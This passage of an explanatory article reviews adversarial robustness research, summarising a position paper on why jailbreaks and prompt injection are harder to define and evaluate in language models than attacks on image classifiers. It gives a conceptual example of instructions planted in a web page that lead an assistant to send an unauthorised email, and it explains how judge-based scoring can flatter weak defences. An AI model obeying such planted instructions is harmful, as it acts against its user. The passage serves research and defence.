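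*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers could also exploit a weakness without gradients, by trial and error. Some attackers do adapt to machine learning. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), spammers gradually change their methods to get past Gmail's filter.

### Are the problems harder with language models?

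Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue in *Position* that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate in language models than in image classifiers. Much of their argument concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give answers its developer has tried to prevent.

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | A wrong label | A harmful answer, with no formal definition of "harmful" |
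| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, for example | Write any text, and in some studies retrain the model |
| How researchers find strong attacks | They follow the gradient | Often by hand, because text cannot change by tiny amounts |
| How researchers score a defence | Accuracy on a test set | Often by asking another language model to judge the answers |

The scoring problem can make a weak defence look strong. If a defence filters answers with a model much like the judge's, both models will tend to miss the same harmful ones, so the defence gets a nearly perfect score. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat.

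Prompt injection is easier to define. An attacker puts instructions in something an AI assistant will read, such as a web page, to make it do something its user did not request. Researchers can check whether the assistant sent an unauthorised email, for instance, although they still cannot list everything an attacker might write. Such attacks come close to what the competition report warned about, which was someone taking control of powerful AI. But simple instructions written by a person often work, so the danger already exists, and attackers don't need most of the mathematics that researchers developed for images.

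Rando and colleagues consider the objection that these problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. They answer that both kinds of work are useful, but researchers should say which they are doing. A study of a real vulnerability can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely. Research meant to advance understanding should use narrow, well-defined problems, because researchers have little hope of solving the broader ones if they cannot solve these.

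That is good advice, but the paper's full title goes too far in denying that the field is making any progress. The researchers accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average. They argue more convincingly that determined attackers still succeed against most models. They also report, based on work from 2024, that people find better attacks than automated methods do, but automated methods may have improved since.

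### What happened at Google after 2018

Public records only partly cover this research at Google after 2018. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)* (2018) lists Google Brain and three universities among the contest's organisers. The experiments on human vision continued until at least 2023.

Some of the people involved continued this work elsewhere. Catherine Olsson, who helped organise the unrestricted challenge, later assessed grants for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose GitHub account now holds the challenge's code. Olsson was one of the investigators when Open Philanthropy recommended $330,000 for David Wagner's research on adversarial robustness at UC Berkeley. It also recommended $265,000 for Cihang Xie, whose team had come second among the defences in 2017, and described both grants as ways to improve AI safety. Carlini, who also helped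 organise the challenge, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025, according to a post listed in the *‘adversarial examples (AI)’ directory*.
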